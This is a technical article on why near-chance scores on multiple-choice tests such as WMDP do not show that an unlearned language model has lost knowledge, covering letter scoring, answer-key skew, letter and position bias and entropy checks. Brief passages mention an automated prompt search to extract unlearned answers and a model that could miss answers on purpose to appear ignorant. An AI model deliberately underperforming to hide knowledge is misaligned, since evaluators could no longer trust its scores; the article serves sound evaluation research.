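# Answer-letter collapse and position bias in multiple-choice tests of unlearned language models

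## How four-option tests are used to judge unlearning

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. Researchers often check whether it worked on a large language model by asking the model four-option multiple-choice questions about the unwanted subject before and after the procedure. If accuracy drops from well above 25% to about 25%, the score expected from blind guessing, they count the knowledge as gone.

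Language models memorize parts of their training text, and there are several reasons to make them unlearn some of it. The text can include personal data, which people have a right to have deleted under the European Union's data-protection regulation. It can also include copyrighted books, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Four-option tests have become the usual way to measure unlearning of weapons-related knowledge.

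The cleanest remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted material, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead adjust the weights of the finished model (the base model) to produce an unlearned model. They hope it will act as if the material had never been in its training data, which is how *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal. The material to remove is the forget set, and the material whose knowledge should survive is the retain set. Most methods fine-tune the base model on a weighted sum of two losses, one that damages performance on the forget set and one that protects the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget-set loss.

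### Two ways of making a model forget

Gradient ascent is the older and simpler approach. A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to a text $y$ following a prompt $x$, and ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent instead makes the text in the forget set less probable, by minimizing the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over that set.

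The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. A text can always become more improbable, and the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing it. Zhang and colleagues tried gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of invented authors, and saw the model's general usefulness fall quickly to zero while its answers turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the bare logarithm with

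$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Write $r$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ on each example. At the start $r$ is 1 and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin identically. Once a text has become a hundred times less probable than it was under the base model, the weight with $\beta = 1$ is about 0.02 and the pushing has nearly stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is still about 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, under the assumptions of their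 theory, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. That is a statement about speed, and it leaves open how far a given training run will go.

The other family leaves output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. Its best-known member is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced together with the test that most of this literature uses. RMU picks one layer and a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. It then trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text move towards a scaled-up copy of that vector:

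$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets the size of the target vector. A second, separately weighted term penalizes any change in the activations on retain-set text. Li and colleagues found that the size of the new activations causes the damage, because the later layers have difficulty processing them. An earlier version of the method steered towards a carefully chosen direction, but a random one worked equally well.

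Neither family specifies what the model should answer once the knowledge is inaccessible. NPO makes certain texts improbable and RMU moves certain activations to an arbitrary place, and how the model then responds to a question is a by-product. A third family trains the model to reply "I don't know" or something similar to questions about the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods into these three groups and notes that researchers use the third less, partly because it does worse on multiple-choice tests.

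### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

Publishing a test of how to make a weapon would itself spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues collected proxy questions about knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind, comes before it, or is one component of it. They chose the multiple-choice format because it can be scored automatically and lets any research group repeat the measurement.

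RMU does not train on the test questions. Its forget set for biosecurity consists of scientific papers, including those the question writers drew on. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from GitHub, the code-sharing site. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. So RMU disrupts how the model processes running prose on a subject, and the test measures how well the model answers exam questions on it. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of training because they wanted a method that removes knowledge of a field, not just the ability to answer a list of known questions. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of ordinary competence.

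The researchers used MMLU and MT-Bench to test what models retained after unlearning. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge that also has four options per question. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the fluency and helpfulness of a model's conversation.

### From prompt to score

Li and colleagues ran the test through a widely used piece of software, the lm-evaluation-harness, in its default format with no worked examples. With a harmless question in place of a real one, the model receives this text:

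```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.

Which organ pumps blood through the human body?
A. Liver
B. Heart
C. Kidney
D. Lung
Answer:
```

The model does not write a reply. A language model works by giving every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text, and the higher the logit, the more probable the token. The software looks up four of these numbers, those for the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the letter with the highest as the model's answer. This is letter scoring. (Other protocols score the wording of each option and ignore the letter.)

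Suppose the correct answer is B and the four logits after "Answer:" are 14.1 for A, 17.3 for B, 13.0 for C and 12.6 for D. The model gets the point because B has the highest logit. B has about 94% of the probability among these four tokens, but the margin does not affect the score. If the logits were instead 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.3, the answer would be D, and the software would record this near-tie the same way as a confident mistake. Letter scoring always records an answer, even when all four letters are very improbable and the model would have continued with something else if left to write freely.

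Accuracy is the share of questions on which the chosen letter matches the answer key, the list of correct letters. For $N$ questions with correct letters $k_i$ and logits $z$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} z_\ell(x_i) = k_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Everything else about the model's behaviour on the question drops out at this step.

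### Reading a score near 25%

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and reported these accuracies, in per cent, before and after:

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The WMDP paper notes beside its results that random guessing would score 25%, describes the first two models as near that level, and concludes that RMU can unlearn both subjects. Earlier, it gives the general principle that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". Later users of the benchmark have sometimes dropped the word "likely".

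A model that has no idea which of four options is right can only guess, so over many questions its accuracy settles near 0.25. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states the criterion: "A successfully unlearned model should exhibit an accuracy near random guessing". The paper explains that the proper comparison would be with a model that never saw the forget set, but nobody has that model, since having it would make unlearning unnecessary. It therefore suggests random guessing as a substitute for that model's score on multiple-choice tests.

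Liu and colleagues' own method meets the criterion without changing the base model's weights. When a separate classifier detects a prompt on the forbidden subject, the system adds noise to the numerical form of the prompt before the model processes it. Zephyr-7B then scores 24.7% on biosecurity, 26.5% on chemistry and 24.4% on cybersecurity, closer to 25% than RMU came, and its MMLU score is unchanged. The knowledge is still in the weights. Liu and colleagues say they aim only at the outputs, which is reasonable for a company that lets users query a model without giving them the weights. But a reader could not tell from the score alone whether a method had removed the knowledge or only changed the outputs.

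Li and colleagues did not rest their case on accuracy alone. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option out of the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would break the unlearned Yi-34B, using one question from each subject. It got the answers out of the base model in fewer than 50 steps, and after 2,500 steps the unlearned model was still producing gibberish. The other test scores help them too. Zephyr-7B's chemistry accuracy was 45.8% both before and after RMU, and its MMLU accuracy barely changed, so the unlearned model could still answer four-option questions in this very format when the subject was a different one. Whatever went wrong on biosecurity was specific to that subject or its close neighbours. (The damage did spill over: accuracy on MMLU's virology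 questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that RMU unlearns too much.)

The practice has been ambiguous from the start. The criterion is how close accuracy is to 25%, the score expected from guessing, but the results tables mark WMDP accuracy with a downward arrow, meaning that lower is better. These standards conflict below 25%, where a lower score is further from guessing. When Liu and colleagues unlearned the economics questions of MMLU, their method scored 20.6% and RMU scored 27.3%. They counted both as successes and their own as "perfect", although 20.6% is further from 25% than 27.3% is.

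*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, and presents its method as an improvement on RMU because the method scores lower. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) also use WMDP accuracy as their first measure of whether forgetting worked, and hope to see it close to 25%, which they describe as random selection. They caution that low accuracy alone does not show whether a model will admit its ignorance when asked an open question.

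Fan and colleagues put a question from the forbidden subject to two unlearned versions of Llama-3 8B Instruct, one made with NPO and the other with RMU. Under letter scoring, both chose D, which was wrong, and so both counted as having forgotten. When they had to write an answer, they produced nonsense. One question is little evidence about the rest of a test, and a model that had lost the knowledge would also get many questions wrong. But it would be odd for a model that was only ignorant and guessing to write nonsense. The example raises the possibility that something other than lost knowledge could produce a score of about 25%, which is what a model without the knowledge would get.

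## Why a 25% score does not show ignorance, and what answer counts add

A score of about 25% does not show that a model has forgotten the tested knowledge. Researchers who read it that way reason that a model without the knowledge can only guess, and that guessing scores about 25%. Even if that is true, a model that still has the knowledge, or one whose way of answering has broken, might also score about 25%.

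### Where the inference fails

It is easy to build a system that has the knowledge and scores 25%. Liu and colleagues did so when they added noise to the prompt and left the weights alone. *ICCU* (2026) describes a method that works through rules in the prompt. The model gets a fifth option, E, to pick whenever a question matches a rule about the forbidden subject, and the scoring procedure then pushes expected accuracy on those questions toward 25% by design. That number carries no information about what the model could have answered. (Evaluators who credit every unreadable reply with a quarter of a point build in the same 25%.)

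As a comparison, Liu and colleagues also tried plain instructions, telling each model that it knew nothing about the subject and should get such questions wrong. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.0% for Yi-34B-Chat and from 76.5% to 54.4% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, though neither model's weights had changed. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would score 0%. One that followed them somewhat better than Yi-34B-Chat did would score 25% with all its knowledge intact.

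It is also doubtful that ignorance produces a 25% score, at least on WMDP. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biosecurity questions, so a test-taker who knew no biology and always picked the longest option would score about 42%. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear, and the small model gemma-2b-it tended to choose them even when they were listed first. It answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, it still chose the correct option in every order after the researchers deleted the question from the prompt.

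A model that had never read about biosecurity should still score above 25% by using cues in the wording of the answer options. A model that drops to 25% seems to have stopped using these cues too, which ignorance of biosecurity would not explain. This evidence is only suggestive, since some models may never have used the cues.

Some of the tested knowledge may come from outside WMDP's forget set. *SHRED* (2026) took the longer words from each correct answer and searched for them in the forget set. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. The search is crude and would miss answers that consist of numbers or short commands. Still, it suggests that a model retrained without the cybersecurity forget set could answer many of the questions. If so, an unlearned model that scores 25% has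 lost more than it should have, or has stopped answering properly.

### What a content-blind model scores

Content-blind answering means choosing options without regard to what they say, whether by a constant letter or at random. Its expected score depends on only two things. Let $k(r)$ be the share of questions whose correct letter is $r$, and $f(r)$ the share of questions on which the model answers $r$. If the answers are independent of the key, the probability that the correct letter is A and the model also answers A is $k(A) \times f(A)$. The same holds for the other letters, and adding up the four ways of being right gives

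$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_{r \in \{A,B,C,D\}} k(r)\, f(r)$$

With an even key, every $k(r)$ is 1/4. It comes out of the sum as a common factor, and since the shares $f(r)$ must add up to 1, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{r} f(r) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The expected score does not depend on how often the model picks each letter. It is 25% for a model that always answers A, a model that guesses uniformly at random, and anything in between. Test writers balance their keys so that favouring one letter does not raise the score, but this also means that accuracy does not reveal such a preference.

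### A worked example with an uneven key

Suppose a test has 1,200 questions, and the correct letter is A for 240 of them, B for 300, C for 330 and D for 330. The shares $k$ are then 20%, 25%, 27.5% and 27.5%.

A fair guesser is right on each question with probability 0.25, so its accuracy over $N$ questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / N}$, or 1.25 percentage points for 1,200 questions. About 95% of fair guessers would score within 1.96 standard deviations of 25%, between 22.55% and 27.45%.

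| Share of answers A/B/C/D | Expected accuracy | Position relative to the band |
|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 25.0% | centre |
| 100/0/0/0 | 20.0% | far below |
| 0/100/0/0 | 25.0% | centre |
| 0/0/100/0 | 27.5% | at the upper edge |
| 10/10/70/10 | 26.5% | inside |

None of these models answers based on the options, yet a reader who saw only the accuracies would draw a different conclusion about each. The model that always answers A scores four standard deviations below chance. Lower accuracy is usually read as a sign of more unlearning, so this model would be judged the most thoroughly unlearned of the five. Gu and colleagues, for example, write that lower accuracy on WMDP "indicates a stronger unlearning effect".

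The model that always answers C gets 330 questions right. A test-taker who knew 40 answers and guessed the other 1,160 would also expect to get 330, so a reader who corrects for guessing would credit this model with slight residual knowledge. The last model in the table gives 70% of its answers as C and 10% as each other letter, and the formula gives

$$0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.275 \times 0.70 + 0.275 \times 0.10 = 0.265$$

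That figure is an average. If the model picks letters at random in these proportions, its score would vary by about one percentage point either way and would be above the band roughly one time in six.

A score inside the band also does not reliably rule out real knowledge. A model that knew 36 of the 1,200 answers and guessed the rest would average 27.25%, which is inside the band, and on a test about weapons those 36 answers might matter.

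The same arithmetic applies to scores that the field has accepted as chance. On WMDP, the band for fair guessing is 22.6% to 27.4% for the 1,273 biosecurity questions and 23.1% to 26.9% for the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. All six scores that RMU produced on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B lie above these bands. Even the lowest, 28.2% on cybersecurity, is more than three standard deviations above 25%, so these models were not guessing fairly. They may have kept some knowledge, used cues in the options, or favoured a letter that happened to be correct more often than the others, but we cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

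Liu and colleagues' scores of 24.7% and 24.4% on the same two subjects are inside the bands, but their 20.6% on MMLU's economics questions is not. With 628 questions, fair guessing would usually give between 21.6% and 28.4%, and a score as far from 25% as theirs would come up about once in a hundred tries. The low score could be bad luck, or the model could have too often chosen a letter that was seldom correct.

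### How uneven real answer keys are

A test's answer key shows what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. If C is correct for 26.5% of questions, a model that always answers C scores 26.5%. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) gives the keys of several standard tests, including MMLU and ARC (a set of science questions). *RippleBench* (2025) gives the key for its own 352,961 questions, which a language-model pipeline generated from WMDP's biosecurity questions to measure how far the effects of unlearning spread to neighbouring topics.

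| Test | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 22.9% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| MMLU, social science | 21.7% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| ARC | 22.6% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| RippleBench | 10.2% | 37.6% | 44.1% | 8.1% |

A model that always answered D would score 31.1% on MMLU's social science questions, almost exactly what Zephyr-7B scored on WMDP biosecurity after RMU. A longer test does not solve this problem, because adding questions narrows the range of scores expected from random guessing but does not change the score for always choosing the same letter. Correct answers across all of MMLU are spread fairly evenly over the four letters, but with more than 13,000 questions, the expected range for random guessing is only 24.3% to 25.7%, and the scores for always answering A and always answering D both fall outside it.

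The problem is much more serious on RippleBench. An unlearned model that answered C to every question would score 44.1% and seem to have kept much of its knowledge, while one that answered D to every question would score 8.1% and seem to have lost it all.

Language models tend to produce keys like this when they write the questions. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time in the three sets that *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) generated with it. The favoured positions differ between model families. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models often favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C, while almost all of them used D too rarely.

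In the notes published with the WMDP dataset, Li and colleagues do not say how often each letter is the correct answer, but they do report that the cybersecurity questions needed a correction in March 2024 because of "issues with choice randomization". Anyone with the file can count the correct letters in a few lines of code, and a paper that reports WMDP accuracy should also report the four scores a model would get by always answering A, B, C or D.

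*ViSTA* (2026), a paper outside the unlearning literature, already does something like this. It tests models on questions about patients' medical records over time, and reports a baseline that answers every test question in a category with the most common correct letter in that category's training questions. The baseline averages 25.55%, close to chance, but ranges from 21.0% to 30.5% in single categories of 200 questions each, even though the options were in random order. Random ordering spreads the correct answers evenly across the letters only on average, and in a sample of 200 the shares can differ by several percentage points by chance. This baseline is therefore most needed for scores on a single subject within a larger test.

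Testing whether the answer key is even is a weaker safeguard. *CineMME* (2026) reports a chi-square test comparing the letter counts in the key for its 1,600 six-option film questions with equal counts, and finds no significant difference (p = 0.125). But a model that always chose the fourth option would score 18.50%, nearly four points more than the 14.63% it would score by always choosing the last.

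### Counting the answers

These problems are easy to address by counting how often the model chose each letter, because the software has already recorded its answer to each question. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over scientific papers, shows that an unremarkable accuracy score can hide a skew in the answers. Its system scored 84% on 50 questions but answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, even though the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly across the four letters.

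The share of answers given to each letter should be compared with two baselines. A model that answers every question correctly reproduces the answer key, so on RippleBench it would choose C 44.1% of the time, which would not show a preference for C. A model that guesses without bias spreads its answers evenly, whatever the key is. Shares suggest a preference for a letter only if they match neither baseline.

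Entropy condenses the four shares into one number:

$$H = -\sum_{r} f(r) \log_2 f(r)$$

The entropy of the answer counts is 0 bits if one letter takes all the answers and 2 bits if the four letters take equal shares. The 10/10/70/10 model has an entropy of 1.36 bits, and a perfect model on RippleBench would have 1.68. Entropy is convenient for following a model through training or comparing many models at once, but it does not show which letter a model chooses most often, so a model that always answers A has the same entropy, 0, as one that always answers D.

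Recall per correct letter is the share of questions with a given correct letter that the model gets right. A content-blind model answers C, for example, just as often when C is wrong as when it is right, so its expected recall on each letter equals the share of its answers that go to that letter. A model with some knowledge tends to have higher recall than that.

The full picture is a table of correct letters against chosen letters. For the 10/10/70/10 model and the invented key, the expected counts are:

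| Correct letter | Answers A | Answers B | Answers C | Answers D | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (240 questions) | 24 | 24 | 168 | 24 | 10% |
| B (300 questions) | 30 | 30 | 210 | 30 | 10% |
| C (330 questions) | 33 | 33 | 231 | 33 | 70% |
| D (330 questions) | 33 | 33 | 231 | 33 | 10% |

The proportions are the same in every row, so the correct letter has no influence on the answer. In real data the rows differ a little by chance, and a chi-square test of independence tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The count expected in each cell under independence is the row total times the column total, divided by $N$. The test squares the difference between each cell's observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. For a four-by-four table, a sum above 16.9 would occur less than 5% of the time if the answers were independent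 of the correct letter.

The test needs a reasonable number of answers in each column. When a model gives the same letter every time, all its answers fall in one column and the test can't be run. Such answers don't show whether the model has any knowledge, because they don't vary with the question.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark on the chemistry of water and minerals, has an example of a strong preference combined with some knowledge. Anthropic's Sonnet model, answering without tools, chose C on 101 of 200 questions, although C was correct on only 48. Its recall was 68.8% on questions where the answer was C and 12.8% where it was B. Working back from these figures, Sonnet answered C on 33 of the 48 questions where C was right and on 68 of the 152 where it was wrong, or 69% against 45%. Luck would produce a gap that wide well under 1% of the time. So Sonnet leaned heavily towards C,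 but the content of the question still affected its answers. (A strong enough preference can hold accuracy at chance while some knowledge remains.)

Another check is the total probability the model gives the four letters, which letter scoring ignores. Suppose the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.2%. The recorded answer is A, but the total is only 1.1%, so the model would have continued with some other token 98.9% of the time. If the base model's total was close to 100% on the same questions, unlearning has broken the answer format, and the recorded letters are a poor guide to what the model would actually reply.

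### What to compare the counts with

A lopsided answer count after unlearning does not by itself show that unlearning caused it. On the PHREEQC questions, models that had not been unlearned showed very strong letter preferences when they had no tools and could not work out the answer. GPT-5.4 chose B on 109 of 200 questions, although B was correct on only 47, and it correctly answered only 7.9% of the questions whose answer was A. The preference almost vanished when models could work out the answer with tools. Sonnet's recall with tools was between 83.0% and 88.1% on every letter.

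A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject may also collapse onto one letter, because it may fall back on the letter it always favoured when uncertain. The base model's answer counts, especially on questions it got wrong, help distinguish this from damage to the answer format. If the base model answered C on most of those questions, an unlearned model that answers C on most of the forget-set questions may just be uncertain more often. A preference for a new letter, or a much stronger preference than the base model ever showed, is better evidence of format damage.

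The base model's answer counts also matter for interpreting the size of the drop. *WOVEN* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, found that its base model preferred some letters and that training made its choices more even. It points out that this alone raises accuracy where the preference had lowered the base score. By the same logic, an unlearning procedure that adds a letter preference can lower accuracy without removing any knowledge.

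*Leak@k* (2025) directly compared models before and after unlearning. It added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biosecurity questions and counted the option with the most probable text as the model's choice.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E ("don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 12.4% |
| After RMU | 9.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 62.5% |

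In the first row, the base model chose the fifth option on about one question in eight, so most of RMU's 62.5% is a change from the base model. It is harder to say whether that change is an admission of ignorance, because the option always has the same wording and the same place in the list, and a model might settle on it for either reason.

The RMU model gives most of its answers to E, the added fifth option. The rest are split almost evenly among the four original options (25.6%, 22.9%, 26.7% and 24.8%), so someone who counted only those four would see nothing unusual.

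Answer counts on the retain set show how far the change reaches. If the model also favours one letter on ordinary history and physics questions, unlearning has damaged its general ability to handle the multiple-choice format. If the preference appears only on the subject targeted for unlearning, the model can still use the format, and something about that subject triggers the preference. RMU's nearly unchanged MMLU scores rule out such general damage, since a model that answered every question with one letter would have scored between 23% and 27%.

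An even spread of answer letters does not prove that a model is ignorant. Suppose a filter replaced each answer from a fully informed model with a randomly drawn letter. The letter shares would be even, the entropy would be close to 2 bits, recall would be about 25% on every letter, and the independence test would find no link between question and answer. A model that knew nothing and guessed evenly would produce the same results. So would a model that knew every answer, missed three quarters of them on purpose and spread its wrong answers evenly. Letter counts can reveal such a link or a preference for certain letters, but they cannot reveal knowledge that never affects the choice of letter.

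### Entropy as evidence of removal

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use entropy to distinguish models that have lost a fact from models in which added facts only obscure it, which they call obfuscation. They define unlearning as successful when the model is as uncertain about the fact as a model trained without it. An obfuscated model should be less uncertain, because its probability has moved from the right answer to a few decoys.

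They compute entropy for each question separately, from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters, and then average over questions. This differs from the entropy of the letter counts, and the two measures can give opposite results. A model that is certain of its answer on every question, but chooses different letters across questions, has zero entropy per question and may have a perfectly even letter count. If a model is almost undecided on every question but always finds A slightly more probable, its entropy per question is nearly the maximum, even though all of its recorded answers are A.

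The forget set was facts about people from Wikipedia, two at a time, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As an example of obfuscation, Sun and colleagues used WHP+, which trains the model on generated passages about other people, with the target's name substituted in. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model on generated multiple-choice questions about the target until it gives every option letter the same probability, while a second loss term preserves its answers about other people. They then asked 238 questions with five options each, so chance was 20% and the maximum entropy was 1.61 nats. One wrong option in each question came from WHP+'s decoy passages.

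| Model | Accuracy | Entropy per question | Probability of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.26% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| WHP+ | 36.73% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| DF-MCQ | 18.86% | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The averages fit the theory well. WHP+ moved probability to the decoy and left accuracy above chance, while DF-MCQ's probability distribution ended up flat. The results for individual pairs of people are more informative. On one pair, the base model got every question right and both unlearned models scored 18.18%, which works out to 4 of 22 questions. Accuracy could not distinguish the two unlearned models, but entropy was 1.22 for WHP+ and 1.61 for DF-MCQ. On another pair, WHP+ scored 71.79%, well above the base model's 48.72%, so its average hides a drop on one pair and a rise on another.

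Sun and colleagues also found clear content-blind answering on yes-no questions. After WHP+, the model answered "Yes" to every question about the target people. It therefore scored 100% where "Yes" was correct and 0% where "No" was correct, exactly as the constant-letter formula predicts for one-sided keys. Yet its entropy per question was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a possible 0.69, so the model was far from certain, and entropy alone would not have revealed the collapse. The pattern did not extend to questions that left out the targets' names, and it became stronger with more decoy passages and with higher learning rates.

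An entropy of 1.61 is weak evidence by itself that DF-MCQ removed the knowledge, because DF-MCQ trains the model to produce exactly that flat distribution on questions of this kind. A model could learn to spread its probability evenly over the letters whenever a certain name appears and still keep the facts. The measure also discards the total probability on the letters, because Sun and colleagues rescale the letter probabilities to add up to 1 before computing it. They report that the total is very close to 1, which makes a broken format less likely here. The flat distribution may also go too far by their own definition. A model never trained on text about the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi could still guess from his name that he was born in Italy, so its distribution should be slightly uneven.

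Their better evidence comes from questions DF-MCQ did not train on. Asked open questions about the targets, the model said it had no information 92.72% of the time, against 9.23% for WHP+. But the flattening also affected related questions that did not concern the targets' personal details and should have been left alone. Accuracy on these fell from 76.73% to 63.19%. On the yes-no questions, the DF-MCQ model answered "Yes" 78% of the time when that was correct and between 58% and 66% of the time when it was wrong. That gap may reflect some knowledge, but "Yes" was correct for only 23 questions, which is too few to tell.

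## Letter preference, position preference and format failure

A lopsided answer count can have several causes. D was always the last option in *PageRecall*, so the system that answered D too often may have favoured either the letter or the last position. Letter scoring may also record an answer of D for a model that did not write a letter.

A letter preference is a tendency to output a particular label, such as D, wherever it appears in the list. A position preference is a tendency to choose the option in a particular place, such as the last, whatever its label. A format failure is a reply that names none of the offered options, such as gibberish, a refusal or an essay.

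### Tests that tell them apart

Suppose a model is asked which organ pumps blood, with the options A. Liver, B. Heart, C. Kidney and D. Lung, and it answers D. The answer may reflect a false belief that the lung pumps blood, or a preference for the letter D or for the last position. Two changes to the question separate these explanations. The first reverses the options but keeps the labels in place, so that D now stands beside "Liver". The second keeps the options in place but reverses the labels, so that the list reads D. Liver, C. Heart, B. Kidney, A. Lung.

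| Version | Believes "Lung" | Favours the letter D | Favours the last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D (Lung) | D (Lung) | D (Lung) |
| Options reversed | A (Lung) | D (Liver) | D (Liver) |
| Labels reversed | A (Lung) | D (Liver) | A (Lung) |

Reversing the options shows whether a model picks "Lung" for its content or from habit, but it doesn't separate a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last place, because D is still last. Reversing the labels separates those two preferences, but a model that favours the last place then gives the same answer as one that picks "Lung" for its content. An evaluator therefore needs to make both changes on many questions, since a single answer proves little.

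*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, varies both the order of the options and their labels. It presents each four-option question in four orders, so that each option appears once in each position. Separately, it keeps the order fixed and either replaces the letters with numbers or reverses the letters. Many other studies only move the options. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D, but it acknowledges that this method cannot show whether they avoided the letter or the last position.

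Evaluators can also replace the labels with lower-case letters, digits or the names of Greek letters. This is a weaker test than reversing them, because the new labels usually come in a familiar order of their own. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has an example. The model LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured A when the labels ran ABCD and also when they ran DCBA, so it followed the letter from the first place to the last. With digits, it favoured 1 in both directions. Someone who had only replaced ABCD with 1234 would have seen the model stay on the first option and wrongly concluded that it favoured the first place. (Another model in the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had both habits.)

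If the labels are removed, the model has no letter to favour, so any remaining bias must come from the options' positions. But the model then has to produce the text of an option instead of a letter, which could itself change its answers.

None of these changes detects a format failure, because letter scoring turns every reply into a letter. To detect one, the evaluator has to let the model write a reply, then read it and apply a rule for what counts as naming an option. A strict evaluator accepts only a bare letter and counts "The answer is B" as a failure, while a lenient one accepts it.

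### Habits that models have before unlearning

Ordinary models also show letter preference, position preference and format failure. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 small open models on 885 statements, such as facts, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Each question asked whether a statement was true and offered the same options: A. Yes, B. No, C. Unsure / Depends, D. Prefer not to answer. Thirteen models answered mostly or only A, although "Yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements.

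Khatun and Brown repeated the test with the options in random order, because a model that agrees with everything would also answer A. Eleven of the 13 models kept answering A regardless of which option it labelled, which rules out a habit of saying yes. The result does not show whether they favoured the letter or the first position, since A still came first.

Six other models mostly failed to name an option, even though Khatun and Brown used a lenient script that searched longer replies for an answer. Some listed all four options without choosing, and others wrote more example questions. Letter scoring hid these failures. Under it, 17 of the 26 models answered mostly or only A, and two answered mostly D. Khatun and Brown also found that the four letters' probabilities summed to practically zero for 17 models, 15 of which gave the same letter almost every time. Letter scoring can therefore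 make a format failure look like a letter preference.

The link has exceptions in both directions. The total was also close to zero for zephyr-7b-alpha, an earlier version of the Zephyr model that is common in unlearning research, but its answers varied and did not depend on the order of the options. Five models with totals above zero, some near 100%, still chose A almost every time.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues made an influential early attempt to separate letter preference from position preference in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models and began by moving the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D.

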